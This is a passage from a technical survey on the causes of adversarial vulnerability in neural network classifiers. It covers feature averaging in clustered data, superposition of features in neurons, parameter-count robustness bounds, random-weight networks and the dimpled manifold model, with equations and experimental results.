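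*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to new data by replacing the single inputs with clusters. The data have k nearly orthogonal cluster centres μⱼ of length √d. Each cluster has a label yⱼ, and each input is a centre plus random noise. With at least k·ln²(d) training examples, every KKT point classifies nearly all new inputs correctly, but a perturbation of length of order √(d/k) along the sum of yⱼ·μⱼ changes the predicted label of nearly all of them. A network with one thresholded neuron per cluster would withstand perturbations of length √d/8. When the noise is small, copying the label of the nearest training example would also withstand perturbations of this length, up to a constant factor, so the training examples contain enough information for a robust classifier.

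The theorem assumes very high dimensions. For ten exactly orthogonal clusters and noise with a standard deviation of 1, it requires more than 50 million dimensions.

### How each neuron becomes an average

The KKT results establish that the network is sensitive to all the cluster directions at once, but they do not say what its neurons have learned. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, conjectured a specific answer. If training starts from very small random weights, they expected a ReLU network to converge, up to a constant factor, to

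f(x) = ReLU(⟨μ₊, x⟩) − ReLU(⟨μ₋, x⟩),

where μ₊ is the sum of all cluster centres with label +1, and μ₋ is the sum of those with label −1. Such a network has in effect only two neurons, each pointing along the average of its class.

*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proved the conjecture in a slightly different setting. The k centres are exactly orthogonal and have length √d, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate, and the two labels cover similar numbers of clusters. The network has m neurons that count towards each label. Gradient descent trains the hidden weights and biases, while the output weights stay fixed.

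The proof follows the amount λⱼ of each centre in a neuron's weights. For a neuron that counts towards label +1 and a cluster j with that label, one step with learning rate η gives

λⱼ ← λⱼ + (ηd/(nm)) × the sum of gᵢ over the inputs i in cluster j that activate the neuron.

Here n is the number of training examples, and gᵢ is, as before, the factor that shrinks as the network becomes more confident of the right answer. Three things keep the amounts equal:

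1. The noise in an input is about as long as the cluster centre, so a random neuron is active on some inputs from nearly every cluster. Because the starting weights are tiny, the first step outweighs them. After it, every training input activates all the neurons of its own class.
2. From then on, each cluster of the class pushes every one of these neurons at each step, and the clusters have similar numbers of examples.
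3. If the network is less confident about one cluster, gᵢ is larger there, so that cluster pushes harder and catches up.

Training on inputs of the other class adjusts a neuron's weights until those inputs hardly activate it, so their cluster centres contribute almost nothing to its weights. Without a threshold like the one in the sparse coding model, each neuron responds to every input of its own class, and nothing in training makes it favour one cluster.

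After enough steps, the weights of every positive neuron are close to a multiple of μ₊, and those of every negative neuron are close to the same multiple of μ₋. Clean accuracy is then nearly 100%, and robust accuracy at a radius of order √(d/k) is nearly zero. The theorem applies after a finite number of steps, which is useful because convergence to a KKT point can be extremely slow. To get near one, Vardi and colleagues kept raising the learning rate and trained until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰. The theorem requires strict assumptions, including a dimension of at least order k¹⁰.

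### The length of the attack

For the averaged network, one can calculate the shortest successful attack exactly if one ignores the noise. Take an input at a positive centre, x = μ₁. Since the centres are orthogonal, the first neuron gives ⟨μ₊, μ₁⟩ = d and the second gives 0. The attacker now subtracts a fraction t of every positive centre and adds the same fraction of every negative one:

x′ = μ₁ − t·(μ₊ − μ₋).

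With k₊ positive and k₋ negative clusters, the two neurons give

⟨μ₊, x′⟩ = d·(1 − t·k₊) and ⟨μ₋, x′⟩ = d·t·k₋.

They are equal when t = 1/(k₊ + k₋) = 1/k, and beyond that point the label flips. The vector μ₊ − μ₋ combines k orthogonal vectors of length √d, so its length is √(kd). The perturbation therefore has length

(1/k) × √(kd) = √(d/k).

No classifier can withstand perturbations longer than half the distance between two centres with different labels. Orthogonal centres of length √d are √(2d) apart, so this limit is √(d/2). For d = 3,072 and k = 10, the limit is about 39.2, but a perturbation of length about 17.5 is enough to fool the averaged network. This perturbation changes the amount of each centre in the input by only a tenth, but the averaged neurons add up all ten changes.

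This is similar to how a dense mixture fails, except that here the neuron has learned only the average. The perturbation again depends only on the data, so it transfers between networks.

The two distances differ by a factor of √(k/2), which is 2.2 for ten clusters and 22 for a thousand. The data would need 20,000 orthogonal clusters for averaging to make a network a hundred times more fragile than necessary.

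### An activation function that separates the clusters

Min and Vidal also proposed a way to avoid averaging without changing the labels or the data. They replaced the ReLU with a polynomial version, the pReLU:

ReLU(⟨w, x⟩)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1).

For an input of length 1, this equals the ordinary ReLU output multiplied by the (p − 1)th power of the cosine of the angle between w and x. It is the ordinary ReLU when p = 1, and a larger p makes the neuron respond much less to inputs that point away from its direction.

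The change matters most early in training, when small neurons turn towards the data before they grow. Each centre that activates a neuron and belongs to the neuron's class pulls the neuron towards it, with a strength proportional to the cosine between them raised to the power p − 1. Suppose a neuron has a cosine of 0.8 with one centre and 0.6 with another. With p = 1, both pull equally, so the neuron turns towards their average. With p = 2, the pulls are in the same ratio as the cosines, so the neuron does not turn between the centres. With p = 3, the pulls are 0.64 and 0.36, a ratio of 1.8 compared with 1.3 for the cosines, so the neuron turns towards the nearer centre.

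In a simulation with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, the ReLU network learned only the two averages, while the network with p = 3 learned all ten centres. The separated solution withstands perturbations up to about √(d/2), in the scale used above. It needs no thresholds because the power shrinks small responses, so with p = 3, adding a tenth of an absent centre to the input produces a response of only a thousandth.

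The 2024 paper's proof of how the neurons turn covers only data points that lie exactly at the cluster centres. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) proved that gradient flow with a polynomial ReLU finds an optimally robust classifier for noisy orthogonal clusters, without adversarial examples in training.

They also tried the pReLU on real images. A two-layer network classified handwritten digits as odd or even, so each label covered five digits. Larger values of p gave higher robust accuracy and slightly higher clean accuracy. However, the neurons did not learn single digits, so the improvement cannot come from the clean separation that the theory describes. The pReLU network was also more robust when it classified all ten digits separately.

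### Labels that name the cluster

Li and colleagues kept the ReLU but changed the labels. They labelled each training input with the number of its cluster and gave the network one group of neurons for each of the k clusters. After training, they added the probabilities of the positive clusters and subtracted those of the negative ones to get a two-class prediction.

With two labels, a picture of a car from the side strengthens a neuron that has begun to detect cars from the front, because both views have the label "car". With cluster labels, the front-view neuron's response to the same picture is an error, so training weakens it. Li and colleagues proved that each neuron's weights then converge to a multiple of a single cluster centre, and that the two-class prediction withstands perturbations of order √d.

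Cluster labels do not guarantee this outcome. A network could give the neuron for cluster j the weights μⱼ plus the sum of all centres on the same side. For an input at centre j, the correct output is then 2d, the other outputs on that side are d, and those on the opposite side are 0. The network classifies every cluster correctly with almost no loss, but a perturbation of order √(d/k) still makes it misclassify. The remedy works because gradient descent, starting from small weights, reaches the separated solution instead.

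The constants in the two theorems are loose. When the labels cover equal numbers of clusters, the proof for the averaged network uses an attack of length 4√(d/k), and the proof for the separated network guarantees robustness up to √d/10. For d = 3,072 and k = 10, these lengths are 70 and 5.5, so the theorems alone do not show that cluster labels help. They show this only with more than 1,600 clusters. The evidence for fewer clusters comes from the exact calculation and from experiments.

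### Experiments with two labels and ten

Li and colleagues first generated 1,000 training examples from ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, with five clusters for each of two labels. As predicted, each neuron was about equally aligned with all five cluster centres of its class when the network was trained on two labels, and with one centre when each cluster had its own label. The network trained on ten labels was also more robust.

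Averaging persisted when they used 50,000 training examples, slightly correlated centres, or centres whose lengths differed by a factor of more than two. It depended on a small learning rate and small starting weights. The need for small starting weights limits where the theory applies, since practitioners usually start from larger ones. Brittleness may not depend on small starting weights, because the KKT theorems hold for any starting point from which training fits the data.

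Adversarial training on the same data also moved the neurons towards single centres, though less completely than training with ten labels did. It worked best with a perturbation radius of 40, about half the distance between two centres, and gave slightly less robustness than the finer labels.

For CIFAR-10, they merged the first five classes into one and the last five into another. They took a ResNet-18 already trained on the ten original classes, replaced its final layer with a small two-layer network, and trained only that network. They used the average activation of each original class as its feature vector. When trained with two labels, the small network again learned averages of the features that shared a label, whereas with ten labels it learned each feature separately. They found the same pattern with image representations from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions.

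In both cases, the earlier layers had already separated the classes. These tests therefore show that a classifier can mix up features that are separated in its input, but they don't show that a whole network averages features when it learns from pixels.

Li and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits, using either two labels or ten, and scored both versions on the same two-class task. The networks trained with ten labels had higher robust accuracy on both datasets, under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. This supports the practical claim about finer labels, but not necessarily the explanation, because ten labels also give a network more information, which could improve its features in other ways.

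Labels can be even finer, marking the parts of an object, such as a head or a wheel. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks became more robust by learning to mark these parts before naming the object. In a talk on this research, Li suggested that language models that can process images could supply such labels on a large scale.

Finer labels may lower clean accuracy. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) compared networks trained on two broad classes with networks trained on the four subclasses of each. The finer labels raised accuracy on the broad task when the dataset was small but lowered it when the dataset was large. They also helped large networks more than small ones. The study did not measure robustness.

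### How well orthogonal clusters describe real classes

Some real data form clusters that are roughly at right angles. Min and Vidal found that after subtracting the average image, two pictures of the same handwritten digit usually have a strong positive correlation, while pictures of different digits have a weak or negative one. CLIP's representations of CIFAR-10 show a similar pattern. Trained networks can also create such clusters. The last-layer activations of each class often gather tightly around their mean, an effect known as neural collapse. Min and colleagues (2025) proved in *Neural Collapse Under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* that this effect occurs for one simple kind of data.

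However, these clusters correspond to whole classes, and the experiments created subclasses by merging classes that have little in common. In one of Min and Vidal's tests, the merged groups had no meaning. The subclasses of a natural class probably have much more in common. Cats of different breeds all have ears and whiskers, so a neuron that averages the breeds would strengthen these shared features.

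The earlier calculation is easy to adapt. Suppose two centres with the same label have a correlation of β, centres with different labels are still orthogonal, and each label covers s = k/2 clusters. If training still learns the average, the label flips at a distance of

√( (d/k)·(1 + (s − 1)·β) ).

For ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, a correlation of 0.5 raises this distance from 17.5 to 30.4, while the best possible distance stays at 39.2. Averaging does much less harm when the features are similar.

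Correlation between features may also make averaging more likely. *Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow* (Simsek et al., 2025) studies a network that has to recover k hidden directions in a regression problem, where the output is a number rather than a class. When the directions are nearly orthogonal, their average is a saddle point, which training can leave. Above a certain correlation, the average becomes a minimum where training can get stuck, and this threshold falls as k grows. It is unclear whether the same happens in classification.

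### Why ten labels do not make a network robust

Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks already learn from ten labels, yet the standard network of Ilyas and colleagues kept only about 4% accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25. A rough calculation suggests that averaging over the many subclasses within each class is not enough to explain this, at least in pixel space. If pixel values typically differ from their average by 0.25, a centred image has a length of about 0.25 × √3,072 ≈ 14. Averaging k orthogonal clusters of this length would put the decision boundary at a distance of 14/√k. For that distance to be 0.25, k would have to be about 3,072, which is as many orthogonal clusters as the images have dimensions.

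Averaging could do more damage in later layers, where the clusters are clearer and a small change in the pixels may already have become a large change in the representation. In that case, finer labels would solve only part of the problem. If a faint perturbation can move an image's representation from the "cat" cluster to the "dog" cluster, a final classifier that separates the clusters perfectly will still label the image "dog". Li describes the clusters as a structure at the level of features and asks whether a model of the pixels could replace it.

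The other mechanisms can also work when each label has only one cluster. Even with more precise labels, a weak, widespread pattern remains and still predicts the label.

Complete separation may not be the right goal for real classes. Wei and colleagues give theoretical evidence from a synthetic model that features shared by several classes help robust classification. A wheel is useful for recognising both cars and lorries, and labels that push a network to treat the two as unrelated could discourage it from using wheels. Complete separation also requires enough neurons. In the theorem on cluster labels, every cluster has its own neurons, which is impossible in a network with more features than neurons.

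## The view that brittleness comes from packing many features into few neurons

A layer with 1,000 neurons has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other. If it represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, and a change in one feature then looks like a slight change in others. Researchers call this packing superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks learn to do this and that it makes them easier to attack. Some researchers now suspect that superposition is a major cause of adversarial vulnerability in general, perhaps the main one. Superposition differs from dense mixtures, which arise even when the network has room for all its features at right angles.

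### Three features in a plane

Suppose a layer has two neurons and must store three features, in amounts x₁, x₂ and x₃. Two neurons define a plane. Give each feature an arrow of length 1 in that plane, with 120 degrees between arrows:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

The layer's activation is h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃. To read the first feature back, the next layer takes the inner product with w₁:

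⟨w₁, h⟩ = x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃.

The last two terms are interference. If only the second feature is present, at strength 1, the three readings are −0.5, 1 and −0.5. A ReLU turns the negative readings into zeros, which recovers the input exactly. If the first and second features are both present at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each feature appears at half its strength. The arrangement works well only if features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs and they rarely occur together.

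The danger is easier to see with more features. Take 10,000 features in 1,000 neurons. Even if their directions are spread as evenly as possible, two of them typically overlap by about 0.03. On an ordinary input with ten features at strength 1, the interference with any other feature has mixed signs and comes to about 0.03 × √10 ≈ 0.1. A threshold of 0.3 would filter it out. But an attacker can change every feature by 0.01, each in the direction that raises one chosen reading. The total interference is then about

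10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 3,

or three times the reading of a feature that is really there. The arithmetic is the same as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, but here the many small weights come from a shortage of room.

### Experiments that change the packing

The network of Elhage and colleagues compresses a list of features x into fewer neurons and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

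Training minimises the squared difference between the input x and its reconstruction x′. There are no classes, so an attack is measured by how much it worsens the reconstruction. The packing is controlled by varying the sparsity of the features. With five features and two neurons, a network trained on dense features stored the two most important at right angles and did not store the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

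They then attacked larger networks of this kind with ℓ2 perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. Gradient attacks worked poorly on very sparse data, because the output ReLUs were mostly at zero and gave no gradient, so they calculated the attacks directly from W. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features per neuron. In a rough calculation that ignores thresholds, with n evenly spread directions in m neurons, an ℓ2 perturbation of length ε can change one reading by up to ε√(n/m). The squared error then grows in proportion to n/m, the number of features per neuron, which may explain the result.

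Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended the experiment to 100 features and 20 neurons, using a gradient attack that adds a little noise first to avoid the problem of missing gradients. They trained 30 networks at different sparsities, and vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a marked dip where the features formed opposite pairs. Networks they trained on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs had fewer features per neuron at a given sparsity, and about half the average interference of the ordinary networks.

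These experiments change superposition only indirectly, by changing the data. Sparser data lead to more packing, but they also change the inputs on which the attack is tested. Networks that learn more features may also be easier to fool because the attacker has more features to work with. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in test data should, if anything, hide the effect, since fewer active features mean fewer open ReLUs for an attack to act through. Comparisons on the same data also support the link, because their adversarially trained networks have less superposition and are less vulnerable. However, many of these networks were more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so the number of features per neuron cannot be the whole explanation.

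Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, moved to classification, where they could vary the packing more directly. Each input contains some evidence for each of k classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The network squeezes the evidence through m neurons and reads out a score for each class. Both steps are linear. With encoder W and class directions w, the best ℓ2 perturbation for raising class b's score relative to class a's is

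δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_b − w_a).

The attack therefore also changes the evidence for other classes, by amounts that depend on how their directions overlap with w_b − w_a. For example, if classes 1, 2 and 3 have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), an attack from class 1 to class 2 moves along (−1, 1). This is at right angles to class 3's direction, so the evidence for class 3 does not change. If class 3's direction is (0.71, −0.71) instead, the same attack changes the evidence for class 3 by 1.4 times as much as the evidence for class 1 or class 2. The two networks have different weaknesses even though both pack three classes into two neurons.

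Perturbations found by PGD had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with those predicted by this formula. This close agreement is expected because the formula holds for any linear network, with or without superposition, and PGD follows the gradient. Stevinson and colleagues got a more informative result by changing the number of classes per neuron. The table gives robust accuracy at a radius of 0.2.

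| Neurons | 1 class per neuron | 2 per neuron | 3 per neuron | 4 per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Adding classes makes the task harder, but that alone cannot explain the fall from left to right along a row, since eight classes in two neurons gave 11.1%, while ten classes in five neurons gave 87.2%. With as many neurons as classes, the network learned orthogonal directions, and none of 1,000 attacks changed its answer without also changing the correct answer. In another test, one class's direction was forced to stay orthogonal to the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change the evidence for that class. This is the most direct intervention on the geometry in these studies, although it shows which direction an attack takes and not how often it succeeds.

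The same set-up can explain why attacks transfer between networks. Rotating all the directions together leaves their overlaps unchanged, so two networks with the same arrangement have the same best attacks. In Stevinson and colleagues' experiments, when the evidence for different classes was independent, networks from different random starts arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Correlating the classes in pairs raised this to 33%. When the correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% of attacks transferred. Transfer depends on the data, as it does for Ilyas and colleagues, but here the data determine how features overlap rather than supplying brittle features.

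### Why adversarial training drops features

Neither study explains why adversarial training should reduce superposition. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that the network drops its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack. The experiments used the same kind of network, with 100 features and 20 neurons, at four sparsities from 0.78 to 0.90. Elimadi counted a feature as dropped if its weight vector was shorter than 0.01. When all features were equally strong, adversarially trained networks dropped more of them than ordinary networks did at all four sparsities.

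Elimadi then multiplied 30 features by 6 to make them strong and 70 by 0.2 to make them weak. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features every time, while ordinary training dropped none at the two highest sparsities. The proposed explanation is that any feature the attacker can overwrite adds to the reconstruction error, and keeping its direction also lets the attacker disturb other features. A network trained on attacked inputs can avoid this disturbance by not representing the feature.

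The clean split depends heavily on the numbers chosen. At a sparsity of 0.9, a typical input contains about three strong features, each with a value near 5.7, so the input has a length of about 9 and the attack has a radius of about 0.9. A weak feature that is present has a value of only about 0.19. The attacker can change it by several times that amount, so there is little point in storing it. The weak features are also non-robust only in the sense of being small. Non-robust features as Ilyas and colleagues define them also predict a class, which these do not because the task has no labels.

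Elimadi also reports that the dropped features interfered more with others than the kept ones did. This is hard to interpret because the paper's interference matrix compares neurons, not features. The four sparsities also come from the range where adversarial training dropped more features than ordinary training. At sparsities of 0.7 and below, both kinds of network dropped most features, and at 0.98 and above, both kept all of them. The result supports a plausible mechanism, but only for a narrow range of conditions.

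### Measurements on image networks

The evidence from large image networks is correlational, because nobody knows how to change the amount of superposition in one without changing anything else. Researchers also have to measure superposition indirectly, because the true features are unknown. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a long list of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them.

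Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18 networks that were adversarially trained on ImageNet at several perturbation radii. With the same number of directions allowed per activation, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' activations more accurately. Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other explanation. However, robust networks might have simpler activations that vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct even if no features overlapped. They also found that adversarial images made with PGD activated about 351 autoencoder features in the network's last stage, compared with 126 for clean images. This is consistent with an attack that acts through many features at once, but other accounts also predict dense perturbations.

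Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found a more complicated pattern. They measured each autoencoder feature's share pᵢ of the total activation and calculated an effective number of features,

F = exp( −Σ pᵢ·ln pᵢ ).

The effective number of features, F, is 100 if 100 features have equal shares, and much smaller if a few dominate. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition. If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should lower superposition, but the direction of the change depended on the task and the network. F rose to as much as twice its starting value in two-class problems and fell by up to 60% in ten-class problems. Networks with 8 hidden units lost features, while networks with 512 gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, F fell by up to half in the early layers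 and rose up to fourfold in the deep layers.

Two groups studied adversarially trained networks of the same architecture and drew nearly opposite conclusions about the deep layers. They used different datasets and different proxies, and neither proxy directly measures overlap between features. One of the proxies, F, rises whenever activity spreads more evenly over the autoencoder's features, whatever the angles between them. Bereska and colleagues say their results do not establish a causal link in either direction, but the results do make it hard to argue that robustness always requires fewer features.

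Stevinson and colleagues studied the final layer, where they could read each class's direction from the weights without using an autoencoder. They trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a bottleneck of between two and ten neurons just before that layer. For classes not involved in an attack, they compared the change in each class's score with the overlap between its direction and the direction of the attack. The correlation was 0.89 with two neurons and 0.16 with ten. In networks without a bottleneck, stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) reduced the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

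The attacks, however, succeeded about as often with ten neurons as with two. At a radius of 2/255, robust accuracy was 11.5% with two neurons and 13.8% with ten, while clean accuracy was 57.6% and 89.1%. The attack therefore broke about 80% of the correct answers with two neurons and about 85% with ten. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that brittleness is not just a side effect of low capacity, which seems right. But giving every class its own neuron in the last layer also seems not to have made the network more robust. Superposition in earlier layers might still be responsible, though the experiment did not measure it. In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that it is unresolved whether deep networks in general are brittle for this reason.

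### Deep, narrow networks

Critics of the superposition view have pointed to the effect of a network's shape. Huang and colleagues reported in 2022 that deep, narrow networks were harder to fool than shallow, wide ones with the same accuracy and number of parameters. If narrow layers force more packing, and packing causes vulnerability, the deep, narrow networks should have been easier to fool.

Defenders reply that the view makes no such prediction. Two networks that learn the same features with the same number of neurons should have similar amounts of superposition, whatever their shape. Critics answer that a layer has to carry a certain amount of information about each input, so a thin layer must carry more per neuron. The answer depends on whether superposition is a property of single layers or of the whole network.

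Comparing parameter counts somewhat supports the defenders. Four layers of 1,000 neurons have about as many weights as sixteen layers of 500, roughly four million, but the deeper network has twice as many neurons (8,000 versus 4,000). If different layers store different features, the deep, narrow network may have fewer features per neuron overall. The disagreement will probably continue until someone measures superposition in the networks being compared. Even a clear result would be weak evidence by itself, because depth also changes much else about a network.

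### How many parameters robustness requires

If lack of room makes networks brittle, larger ones should at least be able to do better. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved a result of this kind in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, without any assumption about how networks store features. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in output per unit of change in the input. For n training examples with d numbers each, and a model with p parameters, they showed that, up to constants and logarithms,

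Lipschitz constant ≥ √(nd/p).

The result requires noisy labels, a model that fits them to below the noise level, parameters of reasonable size, and inputs from a well-spread distribution such as a high-dimensional sphere. About n parameters can be enough to fit n training examples, but fitting them smoothly takes about nd, where d is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072 ≈ 154 million, so a ResNet-18 with 11 million parameters would have a Lipschitz constant of at least about √14 ≈ 3.7. Both the omitted constants and the fact that photographs vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways could change this estimate considerably.

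The law limits how smooth a small model can be, but it does not imply that a large model will be smooth, because the bound does not determine which solution training reaches. The brittle solutions that Vardi and colleagues analysed, for example, occur at every width. A network can also be steep only in regions far from any real image, which would raise its Lipschitz constant without helping an attacker. The theorem also applies only to networks that fit the noise in their labels.

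Li and Li's account of robust overfitting relied on the result that being robust on new data can take exponentially more parameters than fitting the training data robustly. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning Is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) proved this for ReLU networks, even for some data that a linear classifier could label correctly. If the data lie on a surface with only k dimensions, a number of parameters exponential in k is enough, but in the worst case the number must still grow exponentially with k.

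This bound applies to the hardest distributions. On the clustered data in the feature-averaging theorems, a network with one neuron per cluster is robust, but ordinary training still produces a brittle one, so a lack of expressive power can't explain the brittleness there. Nobody has measured how complicated a robust boundary between real classes of photographs has to be, so we don't know whether networks lack the expressive power to be robust on photographs.

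Larger networks may not be less crowded either. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that as models grow they also learn more features, so the pressure to pack them remains. Thériault's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2024/25), uses methods from physics to study simpler networks, with one network generating data and a second learning from it. For dense Hopfield networks, which store patterns as states of low energy, Thériault derived an exact formula for the second network's adversarial robustness in the noise-free limit, and used it to explain why robustness varies with how the network has learned its data. In restricted Boltzmann machines, a related kind of network, a second network with more hidden units than it needed used only some of them to represent what the first network encoded. If image classifiers behave in the same way,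 some of the extra neurons in a larger network will go unused.

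## Whether adversarial directions carry information or are artefacts of the fit

If crowding in a layer makes a network brittle, the brittle part of what it has learned could be useless for classifying ordinary inputs. Ilyas and colleagues argued the opposite, that an attacker reverses patterns that correlate with the label. The two views disagree about whether the brittle part predicts the label on its own. If it does, a network that gives it up will lose some accuracy; otherwise, a better training method might remove it without that loss.

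| Account | What the attack exploits | Does it predict the label on clean data? |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns in the data | Faint features that go with the label | Yes |
| Weak patch features | A weak feature repeated across many patches | Yes, almost perfectly |
| Averaged features | The average of all features that share a label | Yes, almost perfectly |
| Dense mixtures | Tiny amounts of nearly every feature | The direction does, but the mixture hardly affects the output on any single clean input |
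| Interference | Overlap between features that share neurons | No |
| Artefacts of the fit | Directions that the data barely constrain | No |

The rows can mix in practice. An attack through overlapping features, for example, usually also adds a little real evidence for the target class.

### Networks with random weights

Networks that have never seen any data have adversarial examples too. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied a network with k neurons whose weights are all random:

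f(x) = (1/√k) × the sum over neurons r of aᵣ·ReLU(⟨wᵣ, x⟩).

Each wᵣ has length about 1, each aᵣ is +1 or −1, and the input has length √d, so the inner products ⟨wᵣ, x⟩ behave like standard normal variables. The output typically has size √½ ≈ 0.7, and its gradient with respect to the input has about the same length. If the function is nearly linear, a step of length 0.7/0.7 = 1 along the gradient brings the output to about zero, and a slightly longer one changes its sign. For an input the size of a CIFAR-10 picture, √d is about 55, so the perturbation is less than 2% of the input's length. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, it is about 0.3%.

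The function is nearly linear over this distance because a step of length 1 typically changes each inner product by only about 1/√d. For the smaller picture, fewer than 1% of the ReLUs switch on or off, so the gradient hardly changes. Bubeck and colleagues proved this for networks with more neurons than input dimensions, though not exponentially many. A step along the sum of aᵣ·wᵣ also works, and that direction is the same for every input. They see the result as confirming Goodfellow and colleagues' idea that adversarial examples come from near-linearity.

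Daniely and Schacham had already proved a similar result in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) for networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021), Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri extended it to any fixed number of layers and a wide range of widths. They also showed that a random network with very many layers gives almost the same output for every input, so it has no adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) covers activation functions other than the ReLU.

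These theorems make no assumption about the data. Daniely and Schacham point out that the theorems apply even where some other classifier would be robust. An adversarial direction can therefore exist without carrying any information about the task.

However, a random network has not learned to classify anything, and training changes both its outputs and its gradients. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear in the same way. Daniely and Schacham ran a small test on networks of two to eight layers trained to tell odd digits from even ones. With the images rescaled to length 28, they found an adversarial perturbation only a few units long for most of 1,000 digits. This matches the scale in the theorems, but networks that had learned brittle features could give the same result.

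### Weights that training never changes

Part of a trained network can also stay random, because gradient descent changes a first-layer weight vector only by adding multiples of training inputs. If all the inputs lie in a linear subspace with fewer dimensions than the input space, training cannot change the part of each weight vector perpendicular to that subspace, so this part keeps its random starting value. An attacker can exploit these random weights by moving an input off the subspace, even when the network is accurate on real data.

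Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, calculated how steep the network is in those directions. If ℓ of the d input dimensions lie outside the data's subspace, and k of the m neurons are active on an input, the gradient at right angles to the data very probably has a length of at least

√( kℓ / (2md) ).

With half the neurons active and nine tenths of the dimensions unused, this is √(0.5 × 0.9 / 2) ≈ 0.47. The inputs have length of order √d. Training nearly stops once the network is confident, so the output stays small compared with √d, at least for the inputs with the smallest margins. A short step should therefore flip the label.

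Melamed and colleagues also proved that moving along a single direction flips the label of every input, although the distance needed depends on the input. This proof requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)·ln(m²d). For inputs the size of CIFAR-10 pictures, only networks with eight neurons or fewer can meet that condition. The researchers describe the condition as a technical limitation of the proof, and the bound on the gradient does not need it.

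Photographs fit the assumption only roughly. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 directions account for 95% of the variance. The other 2,856 account for the remaining 5%, so training still changes the weights in those directions, and they could contain faint but predictive patterns.

If leftover random weights make a network vulnerable, shrinking them should make it more robust. Melamed and colleagues projected handwritten digits onto a 32-dimensional subspace and trained three-layer networks with smaller and smaller starting weights in the first layer. As the starting weights shrank, unrestricted attacks and attacks off the subspace needed larger perturbations, while the size needed within the subspace hardly changed. In theory, weight decay has the same effect, because each step multiplies the leftover weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. With η = 0.1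 and λ = 0.0005, they shrink to about 14% of their original size after 40,000 steps.

Image classifiers trained with weight decay are still brittle. Crawford and colleagues used λ = 0.0005 and an initial learning rate of 0.1, and their standard network was less than 1% accurate under perturbations of radius 8/255. Weights left over from initialisation also differ between random starts, so perturbations that exploit them should not transfer between networks, but ordinary adversarial perturbations often do. Untrained directions therefore probably explain only a small part of the brittleness of such networks.

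### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) proposed in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* that training itself creates steep slopes in directions in which real images never vary. They assume, as is common, that natural images lie on or near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible pixel values.

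The dimpled manifold model can be illustrated by treating the manifold as a flat horizontal sheet in a three-dimensional room, with pictures of cats and dogs scattered over it. In this model, the boundary between the classes lies almost flat along the sheet, rather than forming vertical walls that wind between the pictures, as one might expect. It dips slightly below each group of cats and rises slightly above each group of dogs, and the network classifies everything above it as "cat". The boundary needs only gentle bends because the network's output can change very quickly in the vertical direction, where there are no training images to constrain it.

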